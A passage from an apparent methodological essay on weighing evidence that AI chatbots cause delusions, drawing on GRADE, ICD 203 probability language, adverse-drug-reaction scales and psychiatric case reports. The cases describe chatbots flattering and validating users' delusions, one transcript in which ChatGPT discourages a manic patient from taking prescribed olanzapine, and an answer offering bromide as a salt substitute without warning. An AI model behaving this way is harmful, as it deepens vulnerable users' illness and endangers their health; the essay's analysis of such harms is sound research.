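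GRADE therefore passes this test, but because the effect is enormous. Second-hand smoke is a harder test because its effect is much smaller. The Surgeon General's 2006 report estimated that non-smokers who live with a smoker have a 20% to 30% higher risk of lung cancer. That is far below a doubling, so the studies stay at low certainty unless the panel upgrades them for a dose-response gradient. Yet few scientists doubt that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer, mainly because non-smokers breathe in many of the same carcinogens and their bodies show traces of them. GRADE has no step that adds a level for this kind of evidence about mechanism.

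### Where mechanism fits

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of WHO, does formally assess evidence about mechanism, alongside evidence of cancer in people and in laboratory animals. To assess mechanism, its panels check whether a substance has any of ten characteristics common among known carcinogens, such as damaging DNA. They can place a substance in the top category, "carcinogenic to humans", even when studies of people are inconclusive, if the animal evidence is sufficient and there is strong evidence that the mechanism operates in exposed people. IARC put ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilise equipment, in this category largely on that basis.

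IARC's categories address general causation, meaning whether something can cause cancer, not how often it does. Regulators first want to know something close to this about a chatbot. But IARC's method depends on decades of knowledge about what carcinogens have in common. There is no equivalent list of traits for software that causes delusions, and chatbots can't be tested on animals. Someone could propose sycophancy as the first trait, but justifying that would require showing that sycophantic models make people ill, which is the point in dispute.

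Some philosophers go further than IARC. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) that establishing a cause normally requires evidence both that it makes a difference to the outcome and that a mechanism links the two. This view, now called evidential pluralism, would have helped with coffee and pancreatic cancer, where the correlation looked convincing but had no good mechanism to explain it. Critics usually object that doctors have often been right to act before they understood a mechanism. Pluralists reply that one needs evidence that some mechanism exists, without knowing every detail. For example, by 1953 researchers had produced tumours in mice by painting them with cigarette tar, long before anyone had traced the damage to particular genes.

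GRADE's developers have reason to be wary of arguments from mechanism. Hydroxychloroquine blocked the covid-19 virus in cell cultures and then failed in trials, and Guyatt and colleagues cite the "misguided enthusiasm" for it as a warning about indirect evidence. People can propose a plausible mechanism for almost any claim of harm or safety.

GRADE panels use mechanism in one place, when they decide how far indirect evidence carries over. A panel could rate the evidence on active smoking as high certainty, then apply it to second-hand smoke with one downgrade, to moderate, because the dose is much lower. That is still higher than the direct studies of second-hand smoke would rate if they earned no upgrade. Guyatt and colleagues describe a similar step for artificial heart valves in patients on dialysis. Direct studies of bleeding in these patients gave very low certainty. Trials in other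 patients showed that warfarin, the kind of blood thinner that people with mechanical valves must take, roughly tripled bleeding. After a downgrade for indirectness, that evidence gave moderate certainty.

The route works only if there is a solid result from a study in people. For delusions, a panel could use a trial in which sycophantic replies made healthy volunteers surer of false beliefs, and downgrade it, probably twice, because a stubborn opinion is not a delusion. Simulations and tests of model behaviour can't be used this way because they involve no people, so there is no effect on people to rate. A sensible panel would describe that evidence beside the GRADE rating without raising the rating, and use it to judge whether a result for one version of a model should apply to another.

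Even that use can mislead, as the history of cigarettes shows. Manufacturers introduced low-tar brands that scored well when a machine smoked them, but people who switched inhaled more deeply or smoked more, and took in much of the tar that the machine had missed. Similarly, a less sycophantic model could score well on fixed conversations, while users who want agreement rephrase their questions until they get it.

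## Likelihood and confidence: the language of ICD 203 and its failures

The other system, ICD 203, is a set of standards for intelligence analysts' written work. Congress called for such standards in 2004, after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and a mistaken estimate that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued ICD 203 in 2007 and replaced it with a new version in January 2015.

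The 2015 version still appears to be in force. ODNI has made two technical amendments, one about the official who hears analysts' complaints of bias and one requiring annual training. Neither ODNI's list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, nor the Federation of American Scientists' list of the same name shows a revision in 2025 or 2026. A revision could be missing from both, because ODNI no longer updates its archived list and the other list omits even the technical amendments. ODNI's list carries a notice that intelligence policies are under review "for compliance with Executive direction".

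### What the directive requires

ICD 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), contains nine standards for analysis, including ones on logic and the use of charts. Four of them apply directly to judging whether a model harmed someone.

Analysts have to describe the quality of their sources. They consider how complete and recent the information is, whether the source was in a position to know it, what motive or bias the source may have, and whether someone may be concealing facts or lying. Suppose a man says that ChatGPT told his sister to stop taking her medication. An analyst would ask whether he read the conversation or heard about it from her, whether anyone else has seen the log, and whether he is suing. He may still be right if he is, but readers need to know about the lawsuit to weigh his account. The same questions apply to a developer's figures about its own model.

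Analysts also have to state how uncertain their main judgements are and why. Where they can, they should name findings that would change those judgements.

Another standard is to keep information, assumptions and judgements apart. A chat log may show that ChatGPT endorsed a user's theory 40 times, which is information. If the user's family supplied the log, an analyst may be assuming that it is complete. The conclusion that the endorsements strengthened the user's belief is a judgement. When an argument depends on an assumption, the analyst should state the assumption and explain what follows if it is wrong. If the family left out conversations in which ChatGPT urged the user to see a doctor, for example, the judgement would be much weaker.

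Finally, analysts have to weigh other plausible explanations. For a user with delusions, these might include a drug, an illness that had already begun, or mania that caused the long conversations with ChatGPT. A diary showing that the delusion began before the first conversation would be strong evidence that ChatGPT did not start it, although ChatGPT could still have made it worse.

ODNI also tells analysts not to "avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". A safety team that concludes only that more research is needed has not met that standard.

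### The probability scale

To express likelihood, analysts choose from seven steps, each with two equivalent terms:

| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
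| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

These percentages express how probable it is that a claim is true, and they are easy to confuse with the share of users a model harms. "The model very likely causes psychosis in at least one user per 10,000" combines a probability of 80% to 95% with a rate of at least 0.01%. The scale cannot express that rate, because its lowest step starts at 1%.

Analysts may also describe their confidence as high, moderate or low. ODNI forbids them from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers mix the two up.

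### Two coins

Someone has tossed a coin 1,000 times and got 500 heads. A second coin has never been tossed and may be weighted towards either side. The probability of heads on the next toss is 50% for both coins, but the first estimate rests on 1,000 tosses and the second only on having no reason to favour heads or tails.

New evidence brings out the difference. Assume that before anyone tossed either coin, every possible degree of weighting was equally plausible. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is then

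(*h* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

If each coin now lands heads ten times in a row, the probability rises to 511/1,012, or 50.5%, for the first coin and to 11/12, or 92%, for the second.

The 50% is the likelihood, and confidence describes the evidence behind it. An analyst can therefore be highly confident that the chance of something is 50%. Someone betting on the next toss should accept the same odds for either coin, but a few practice tosses would be useful only with the second. Similarly, a safety team with low confidence in a judgement has a reason to look for more evidence. It shouldn't also lower the likelihood, because a properly chosen likelihood already allows for the thin evidence.

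Likelihood and confidence are still connected. A National Intelligence University study released by ODNI (2024) describes an imaginary analyst who judges that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow, but has low confidence in the judgement. The researchers call this combination nonsensical. Weak evidence can rarely justify a probability above 95%, just as nobody could justify giving an untossed coin a 95% chance of heads.

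Now take a muddled sentence about a chatbot: "We have low confidence that GPT-4o likely worsened the user's delusions." One reader might think that GPT-4o probably did make them worse, though the evidence is thin. Another might think that it probably didn't. Following ICD 203, an analyst would write two sentences:

> GPT-4o likely (55–80%) worsened the user's delusions. We have low confidence in this judgement because we have only the conversations her family chose to share and no record of her health before they began.

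The second sentence also tells the reader which evidence to look for next.

### No definition of confidence

ICD 203 lists factors analysts may base their confidence on, including the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and their own understanding of the topic. It doesn't define what separates high confidence from moderate or low.

According to the National Intelligence University study, which covers the period up to April 2019, most agencies agreed on three confidence levels but disagreed about the criteria. All of them gave most weight to the quality of sources. Some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. So when two agencies report moderate confidence, a reader can't tell whether they mean the same thing.

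The National Intelligence Council, which produces joint estimates for the agencies, does define its confidence levels, and Marchio (2014) reprints the definitions in *If the Weatherman Can*. High confidence generally means that the information is high-quality or that the question allows a solid answer. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced but lacks the quality or corroboration for a higher level. Low confidence means that the information is questionable or fragmentary, or that analysts have serious concerns about the source.

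A safety team could adopt these definitions, which are much better than none. But the council's definition of low confidence includes information of questionable "plausibility", which is close to saying that the claim is unlikely. That invites readers to confuse confidence with likelihood, which ODNI's rule about separate sentences is meant to prevent.

The coins suggest that analysts could express confidence more clearly by saying how far the probability could move if the most important missing evidence turned up. "We put this at 65%, but the full chat logs could move it to 30% or 90%" is more useful than "low confidence", and writing it makes the analyst think about what the logs might contain.

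### How readers interpret the words

Readers misunderstand the likelihood terms too, even though those have definitions. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 members of the public eight statements from US intelligence reports, such as a prediction that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" get worse. Participants estimated the probability the writers had in mind, giving a lowest, highest and best estimate.

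The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four formats. One group saw only the term. Another could click a link to the ICD 203 scale, and a third could see the percentages by moving the cursor over the term. The last group saw the percentages in brackets after the term. The researchers then measured how much each person's range overlapped the official one.

Their measure penalised answers that were narrower than the official range, even if they lay entirely inside it. Someone who took "likely" to mean 60–75%, for example, scored only 60% against the official range of 55–80%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, reanalysed the data with a measure that gives such answers full marks.

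| Format | Overlap, Wintle and colleagues | Overlap, Mandel and Irwin |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% |
| Link to the scale | 39% | 60% |
| Percentages under the cursor | 40% | 60% |
| Percentages in brackets | 66% | 82% |

On either measure, a link to the scale helped only a little. Fewer than half the people who had the link clicked it, and those who clicked used it for an average of two of the eight statements. Intelligence agencies usually print the scale separately from the judgements, so their readers are probably in a similar position to this group. The participants were volunteers, more than half of them Australian, and officials who read intelligence every week may do better. But it would be rash to rely on that when writing for judges, journalists or the public.

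Bracketed ranges can themselves be misread. In "likely (55–80%)", the range defines the word "likely", but Mandel and Irwin warn that readers may take it for the analyst's own range for the event, which might be 75–85%. An analyst with a narrower or different range in mind should give that range instead.

Other organisations define the same words differently. In ICD 203, "likely" starts at 55%. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, it starts at 60% for NATO and at 66% for the European Food Safety Authority and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. GRADE also has its own definition of "likely", so a safety team that uses both GRADE and ICD 203 should say which definition it means each time.

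### Low confidence and the origin of COVID-19

Readers could easily take "low confidence" to mean "unlikely", as the US agencies' judgements on the origin of COVID-19 show. In August 2021, ODNI reported that four agencies and the National Intelligence Council judged, with low confidence, that the first human infection most likely came from an animal. One agency judged, with moderate confidence, that it most likely came from a laboratory incident. In January 2025, the CIA said it judged, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one.

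The CIA favoured a research-related origin and four agencies favoured an animal origin, all with low confidence. Each chose the explanation it thought more probable while admitting that its evidence was poor. A reader who takes low confidence to mean "unlikely" would wrongly conclude that each agency considered its own explanation improbable.

Both the 2021 report and the CIA's statement put the confidence level and the likelihood in one sentence, which ODNI's rule forbids. Readers also couldn't tell how much more likely one origin was than the other, since "more likely" could mean 51% or 90%.

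There is less evidence for this misreading than for disagreement over the likelihood terms. The National Intelligence University study reports that senior officials' questions showed confusion when a sentence combined likelihood and confidence, but it doesn't count how many were confused or test what they understood. The rule about separate sentences is still worth following because it has no downside.

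### High confidence and Iraqi weapons

In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and was continuing its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles of these weapons and no active nuclear weapons programme. The estimate came before ICD 203, and the National Intelligence University study lists it among several estimates from that period that used confidence levels without explaining them.

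Much of the case that Iraq had biological weapons came from an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball. German intelligence questioned him, and American analysts knew him mostly through its reports. He admitted in 2011 that he had made up his story. Under ICD 203's source criteria, analysts would have had to tell readers how little they knew about him and how much their judgement depended on him.

They also assumed that Iraq was hiding weapons, so they could attribute inspectors' failure to find any to good concealment. Marchio recounts that in 2005 a presidential commission criticised analysts for not adequately stating the assumptions behind their most important judgements. An investigator would make a similar mistake by assuming that a chatbot's missing logs must contain the worst conversations, because the missing logs would then support the accusation whatever had been in them.

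Testing the confidence labels would require comparing how often judgements made with high, moderate and low confidence turned out to be correct. One major error doesn't show that high-confidence judgements are usually wrong. According to the National Intelligence University study, confidence levels have not been shown to convey uncertainty accurately, despite years of revised guidance.

### Do analysts follow the standards?

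ODNI reviews hundreds of finished intelligence reports against the ICD 203 standards. According to Tim van Gelder, whose research group has studied the process, raters mark most of the standards as poor, fair, good or excellent, with two raters agreeing on the marks and a third checking them.

In *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019), van Gelder's group found that agreement between individual raters was poor but became reasonable when the researchers combined the marks of three people who had worked independently. Van Gelder cautions that outsiders don't know how reliable the process is inside the agencies, where raters discuss their marks. Even so, a safety team that wants to check its own reports would do well to use three raters.

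Raters can agree with each other and still measure the wrong thing. Participants in the study said the method encouraged box-ticking. A tired rater can confirm that a report has a paragraph on assumptions without checking whether those assumptions are the important ones. Van Gelder also points out that if managers simply add up the marks, a report with terrible logic could still get a high total.

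Training is also uneven. The DoD Inspector General (2023) warned that some military intelligence analysts might be unfamiliar with the standards because they had no initial training in them. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that the profession's norms come mainly from the common sense of respected insiders, with little scientific testing, and could even make analysis worse. That is a hypothesis, but it is a good reason not to treat compliance with ICD 203 as evidence that a judgement is correct.

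### Words or numbers

If readers understand percentages better than words, analysts could use percentages instead. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) tried this in January 1976, after senior Pentagon officials had complained about vague language. General Samuel Wilson, who became the agency's director that May, thought that analysts should be able to give percentages if weather forecasters could.

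DIA analysts put a percentage on each judgement in selected reports, and a letter from A to C to show their confidence in the source material. The agency then asked 750 readers what they thought, and 128 replied. Most liked the percentages, but there was little enthusiasm for the letters. In July, the DIA extended the percentages to all major judgements in one series of reports and dropped the letters.

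This is weak evidence for numbers. Five in six readers didn't reply, and those who liked the change may have been more willing to answer. The agency also asked whether people found the numbers useful, not whether they understood the judgements better. The percentages continued until at least August 1977 and probably for two more years in some form. Marchio thinks one of the main reasons they ended was that the officials who had pushed for them left, but the archival evidence is inconclusive.

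Analysts at the time raised the serious objection that a percentage would make a hunch look like a measurement. "There is a 73% chance that GPT-4o worsened her delusions" sounds as though someone has calculated it, and a lawyer could exploit that impression in court.

Part of the answer is that a number can be as imprecise as the analyst wants. Under ICD 203, "likely" already means 55–80%, so an analyst who writes "55–80%" claims no more precision than one who writes "likely". A Canadian intelligence unit put scores out of ten beside its probability terms from 2004 to 2011. Staff resisted at first for the same reason as the DIA's analysts. Wintle and colleagues report that the staff got used to the numbers, which also drew more attention to the judgements themselves.

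In 2018, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested the objection more directly by rounding 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world events to a few broad categories, including those that US intelligence analysts use. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, which suggests that the difference between 60% and 75%, both of which round to "likely", is more than false precision.

A common way to score forecasts shows where the loss comes from. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the average score is

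*p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first part is unavoidable, because the event is uncertain. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. Suppose a forecaster correctly puts an event at 79%, but an editor replaces the number with "likely", which a reader takes to mean 67.5%, the middle of the range. The penalty is (0.79 − 0.675)², or about 0.013, which makes the average score about 8% worse. That is a modest loss on one forecast, but the edit discards information without any benefit.

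Analysts' numerical probabilities also match outcomes fairly well. In a 2014 study, David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports and found them generally well calibrated, meaning that events given, say, an 80% probability happened about 80% of the time. The errors were mostly on the side of caution, with probabilities too close to 50%. This is some reassurance for anyone who worries that using numbers leads to overstatement.

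EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that researchers consistently criticise using probability words alone. Mandel and Irwin suggest dropping the words and giving only the analyst's own numerical range. They cite an experiment with 1,202 people, using NATO's scale, in which numerical ranges, with or without words, conveyed the intended meaning better than words alone.

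The research on forecasters scored their predictions about events that either happened or didn't, such as elections and wars. Nobody can directly score a 70% probability that GPT-4o caused a particular user's illness, because nobody can observe whether that user would have become ill without using it. Success at forecasting events therefore doesn't prove that the same people would be good at judging whether an AI model caused harm.

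A safety team can still score its predictions about evidence it hasn't seen yet. Before it obtains a full chat log, for example, it could estimate the probability that the user mentioned the delusion before the chatbot did. After 50 such predictions, it would have some idea of whether the things it rates as 70% likely turn out to be true about 70% of the time. Don Mathis, an analyst who worked on the DIA's reports in the 1970s, said that percentages had not always worked well there, partly because the agency did not track how often its judgements were right.

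## What case reports can show

ICD 203 helps an analyst word a judgement about one person clearly, but it doesn't include questions to ask about that person's illness, as drug safety methods do. A doctor who suspects that a medicine harmed a patient is in much the same position as a psychiatrist treating a ChatGPT user with delusions, because each has one patient, no comparison group and usually several possible causes to consider.

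### Judging a single case

The harm has to begin a plausible length of time after the exposure. An allergic collapse minutes after an injection is easy to attribute, but a delusion that forms over weeks is much harder because nobody can say on which day it began.

Doctors also look at what happened when the patient stopped taking the drug (dechallenge) and when they took it again (rechallenge). Rechallenge is more informative because it amounts to a small experiment on one person. It can even work for psychosis. In 1963, doctors described four people who became psychotic after using cyclopentolate, an eye drop that widens the pupils. Venning (1982), in *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, counts this among that year's convincing reports because there were data on re-exposure.

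Eye drops wear off quickly, though, while a manic episode can last for months after its trigger. Most episodes also end eventually, whatever their cause. Recovery after giving up a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot caused the episode. It would be unethical to ask a recovered patient to start using the chatbot again to see what happens, so any rechallenge will be accidental and probably hard to interpret.

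If harm increases with the dose of a drug, that is also evidence that the drug caused it. For a chatbot, the dose might be hours of use, the number of messages or how strongly the replies agree with the user, and nobody has settled which to use. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose dose was high by any of these measures. Her parents found thousands of messages, going back three months, in which a chatbot suggested that she had supernatural powers. She later recalled staying up at night to talk to it for five hours.

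One woman arrived at hospital manic after a week without sleep. She had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks, had a family history of mood disorders, and probably had a viral infection. Doctors later diagnosed bipolar disorder. Most arguments about cases like hers are about whether the other causes would have been enough to cause the mania without the AI model.

### Points and categories

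*A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (Naranjo, Busto and colleagues, 1981) turns these considerations into ten questions with points for each answer. The drug is rated a definite cause if the total is nine or more, probable if it is five to eight, possible if it is one to four, and doubtful if it is zero or less.

Naranjo and colleagues tested the scale on 63 published cases, with two physicians and four pharmacists as raters. Using only the usual definitions of "definite", "probable" and so on, pairs of raters agreed on 41% to 57% of the cases, with kappas from 0.21 to 0.37. With the scale, they agreed on 83% to 92%, with kappas from 0.69 to 0.86. The question about other causes produced the most disagreement, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the scale on psychosis. Naranjo and colleagues concede that no test can establish which reactions the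 drugs caused.

The World Health Organization's drug-monitoring centre in Uppsala, WHO-UMC, has a system with categories but no points:

| Category | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing and response to stopping; no other explanation; an objective and specific disorder or a recognised drug effect; rechallenge if necessary |
| Probable or likely | Reasonable timing and response to stopping; other causes unlikely |
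| Possible | Reasonable timing, but other causes could explain the event; information on stopping may be missing |
| Unlikely | Improbable timing; other causes plausible |
| Conditional | More data needed or under examination |
| Unassessable | Insufficient or contradictory information that nobody can complete |

In the WHO-UMC system, "likely" has yet another meaning, again with no percentage attached. Delusions can never be rated "certain", the top category, even if they return when the drug is given again, because they are not specific to any one cause. WHO-UMC also warns that these assessments cannot prove a connection or measure how much a drug contributed to an event.

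### The San Francisco case

Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco treated the 26-year-old woman mentioned earlier, whose psychosis followed heavy chatbot use, lost sleep and a prescribed stimulant. Pierre and colleagues call her Ms A. She had a history of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but not of psychosis or mania. After 36 hours without sleep, she began using GPT-4o, partly to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. She spent another sleepless night with the chatbot, and hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her.

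Her doctors stopped the stimulant, tapered her antidepressant and tried several antipsychotics. The delusions went away, and she left hospital after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then took her off the antipsychotic and restarted the other two drugs, and she went back to long conversations with ChatGPT. Three months later, after she had slept little because of air travel, the delusions about her brother returned.

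The recurrence resembles a positive rechallenge, but it is weak evidence that the chatbot caused her delusions because several other things had also changed. She no longer had the protection of the antipsychotic, had resumed a stimulant that can itself cause psychosis, and was short of sleep again. Any of these might have brought the delusions back, alone or together.

The table shows two scores for her case, both using the points from the *Naranjo Adverse Drug Reaction Probability Scale*. The generous rater accepts each apparent link to the chatbot, while the cautious rater answers "don't know", which scores zero, wherever something else could explain it.

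| Question | Yes | No | Generous | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier conclusive reports? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Began after exposure? | +2 | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| Improved when exposure stopped? | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Returned when exposure resumed? | +2 | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| Could other causes alone explain it? | −1 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Returned on a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Toxic level in the blood? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
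| Worse at higher doses or milder at lower ones? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Similar reaction to an earlier exposure? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Objective evidence of the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **5** | **−1** |

The chatbot is a probable cause under the generous total and a doubtful one under the cautious total. Even the answer about timing is disputable, because Ms A asked ChatGPT about an AI version of her brother that she was "supposed to find", which suggests that the belief may have started to form before the chatbot replied. The WHO-UMC category "possible" describes the case better than either total.

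The case against GPT-4o is weaker still. By the time of the second episode, ChatGPT had moved her to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues say that the delusions arose largely without its encouragement. As a test of GPT-4o's sycophancy, the second episode is closer to a placebo than to a rechallenge. Scored that way, the generous total falls from five to two, because it loses the two points for recurrence and one more because she fell ill on the placebo.

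Pierre and colleagues accept the second episode as evidence that the chatbot's role was coincidental. They think the first episode was different, because the log shows ChatGPT helping to form the delusions. They conclude only that new psychosis can emerge "in the setting of" immersive chatbot use, which the case establishes.

### A poisoning that a laboratory could check

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is much less open to dispute. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating. He had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months.

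Bromide can cause psychosis, and the patient's level was 1,700 mg per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. His symptoms improved during three weeks in hospital, and two weeks after he left he was still well without antipsychotics. Bromide scores eight points on the Naranjo scale, or five if the rater thinks his vitamin B12 deficiency could have caused the psychosis, and both scores are in the range for a probable cause.

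Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, argue that some single cases are convincing enough to establish the cause without further study. Such cases include injuries that laboratory tests can trace to the drug, infections with an organism found in the product, and deposits of the drug in the body. A kidney stone made mostly of the drug triamterene shows that the drug at least played a major part. A stone with only a trace of triamterene doesn't show this, because the drug may have settled on a stone that was already forming. Similarly, a chatbot that features in a delusion may have become part of it only after the illness had begun to develop.

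The laboratory result in the bromide case is evidence only for the step from bromide to psychosis. The doctors had no chat log, so the step from ChatGPT to bromide rests on the patient's account. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and said that context mattered, but gave no specific health warning. This makes the patient's account plausible, but it doesn't establish what ChatGPT told him or whether he would have found bromide some other way. In Ms A's case, her psychiatrists could read what ChatGPT told her, but no laboratory test can show that it made her ill.

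### Patients with no earlier mental illness

The case of the Danish man who thought he could predict the stock market is probably the strongest evidence that a chatbot caused new delusions. He had no psychiatric history and took no drugs. His smartwatch recorded about eight hours of sleep on most nights, so lack of sleep is a poor explanation. About three months before he went into hospital, he gave ChatGPT some 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. His family noticed a change in him roughly a month later.

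The evidence on stopping is hard to interpret. He kept writing to ChatGPT in hospital, and it kept confirming his ideas, yet his symptoms seemed to fade within days. He later admitted he had still been psychotic when he left and had known what to say to get out. Three weeks after that, his delusions had gone, although he had never taken the antipsychotic his doctors prescribed.

The patient had been under strain from his master's thesis, a relative's terminal illness and new illnesses in both parents. He and his psychiatrists agree that he would not have fallen ill without ChatGPT. "Possible" is still the safer category, because a first manic episode under stress remains a plausible explanation and nobody knows what effect stopping ChatGPT had. A rater who found that explanation unlikely could reasonably argue for "probable".

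The patient in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* also had no psychiatric history. He was in his thirties and had taken about ten grams of dried magic mushrooms at one event, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total and talked at length to GPT-4o, which told him that he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness". His psychiatrists consider the drugs the more likely cause.

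The case report has better evidence for a narrower harm, that ChatGPT contributed to the patient's refusal of medication. In the emergency department he refused the antipsychotic olanzapine and said that a chatbot's advice had influenced him. In the transcript, ChatGPT did discourage him from taking it. He might have refused it without that advice, though, because people with mania often refuse medication. Weeks later, after his family and doctors had restricted his use of ChatGPT, he stopped taking olanzapine again.

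### What a chat log adds

A chat log records the exposure word for word, whereas doctors investigating a drug often depend on what the patient remembers taking. The log can show who first raised an idea and whether the chatbot ever objected. Ms A's log shows that ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. It also shows that she urged ChatGPT to use "magical realism energy" and that ChatGPT assured her she wasn't crazy. A relative's summary would probably have left out either the warnings or what she urged ChatGPT to do.

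A chat log can also be evidence of the patient's mental state. The Danish man mentioned ChatGPT when he arrived at hospital, but nobody followed it up. Six months after he was discharged, he read a newspaper article about chatbots and delusions and contacted the journalist. His psychiatrist then read the whole log, which revealed for the first time how grandiose the delusions had been. The final diagnosis was a manic episode.

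The counterargument is that a chat log omits most of a person's life. A reader could not have learned from Ms A's messages how much stimulant she was taking. A log may also be incomplete. In the transcript, GPT-4o flattered the man who had taken mushrooms even though he hadn't asked for flattery there. His psychiatrists point out that he may have asked for it in another chat that they never saw.

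A complete log would still not show which came first, the illness or the chatbot's influence. In *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, López González quotes Karthik Sarma, one of Ms A's psychiatrists, about a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. The showers are a symptom of the mania and don't cause it, and the same could be true of heavy chatbot use. A person who is becoming manic will write longer and wilder messages, and a sycophantic model will agree with them, whether or not its agreement affects the illness.

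Journalists referred some of the 19 participants in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* after confirming the real-life events that the logs described. This is good evidence that those users were not making things up, but it does not establish what caused the events.

A log is therefore excellent evidence of what the model did and often good evidence of where a delusion's content came from, but much weaker evidence that the model caused the illness. To judge causation better, researchers need to compare the log with records of sleep, drug use and treatment. The Danish man's smartwatch provided data of this kind for one of the rival explanations. Sarma's team and researchers at Stanford have announced a study that will compare patients' logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records.

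### Collections of cases

Østergaard's group at Aarhus University searched the notes of 53,974 people who had used psychiatric services in central Denmark between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read these separately and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients, and that the possible harm involved delusions in 11 of them. Another 32 had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

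The notes do not show that chatbots harm slightly more patients than they help. Staff did not ask patients about chatbots systematically, and they had more reason to record a delusion about ChatGPT than a pleasant conversation with it. The researchers say the notes are not evidence of a causal effect and cannot provide a rate. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg", but attributes part of the rise in such notes over time to greater awareness among staff.

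The study is useful mainly because it shows that psychiatric staff were recording such problems in ordinary care, so it did not depend on volunteers or journalists. Østergaard says enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That is sensible advice to a patient, but it goes beyond what the notes can establish.

Unlike the Danish series, the newer Vanderbilt series compares two groups of patients. Bergson and colleagues found 28 patients whose psychosis a chatbot had apparently worsened, and 17 patients with psychotic disorders who had used AI without any apparent effect on their illness. In the first group, 61% were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% in the second. This could be because patients are more vulnerable early in the illness, but staff may also take a fuller history when someone first becomes psychotic, and so hear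 more about chatbots.

Most patients with a first psychotic episode had been mentally ill before. Of the 28 patients, 25 had previously taken psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. Bergson and colleagues found another 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. Such delusions evidently occur often enough without a chatbot that their theme alone is weak evidence that a chatbot caused them.

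The largest collection is also the least controlled. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers to an online form that the Human Line Project ran from August 2025 to February 2026. Removing duplicates and unusable answers left 185 reports, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, friends and others. Pairs of raters with clinical experience coded each report, and a third person settled disagreements.

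The raters found delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the user's beliefs. ChatGPT was the chatbot in 68% of all reports, which may simply reflect its popularity. Before the third person intervened, the raters' kappa was 0.52 for whether delusions were present and 0.35 for whether the report described a new mental illness. They agreed far better on concrete matters, with a kappa of 0.80 for lost sleep and perfect agreement on deaths by suicide. A short account on a web form is often not enough to distinguish a delusion from an odd belief. If raters cannot agree on whether an illness was new, the reports are a poor basis for judging whether a chatbot caused an illness or worsened an existing one.

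Reports from relatives and friends were also more likely than users' own reports to describe a loss of insight, by 38 percentage points. This may be because people in the middle of a delusion don't recognise it, or because relatives write in only about the worst cases.

The form's questions affected some of the results. About 55% of users reported a psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 9% of people described by others. The version for relatives and friends had no question about psychiatric history, so the overall figure of 32% is almost certainly too low. That version did include a question about whether the person had said the AI was conscious, alive or real. Belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme among the delusions, at 46%, but the question may have raised that figure.

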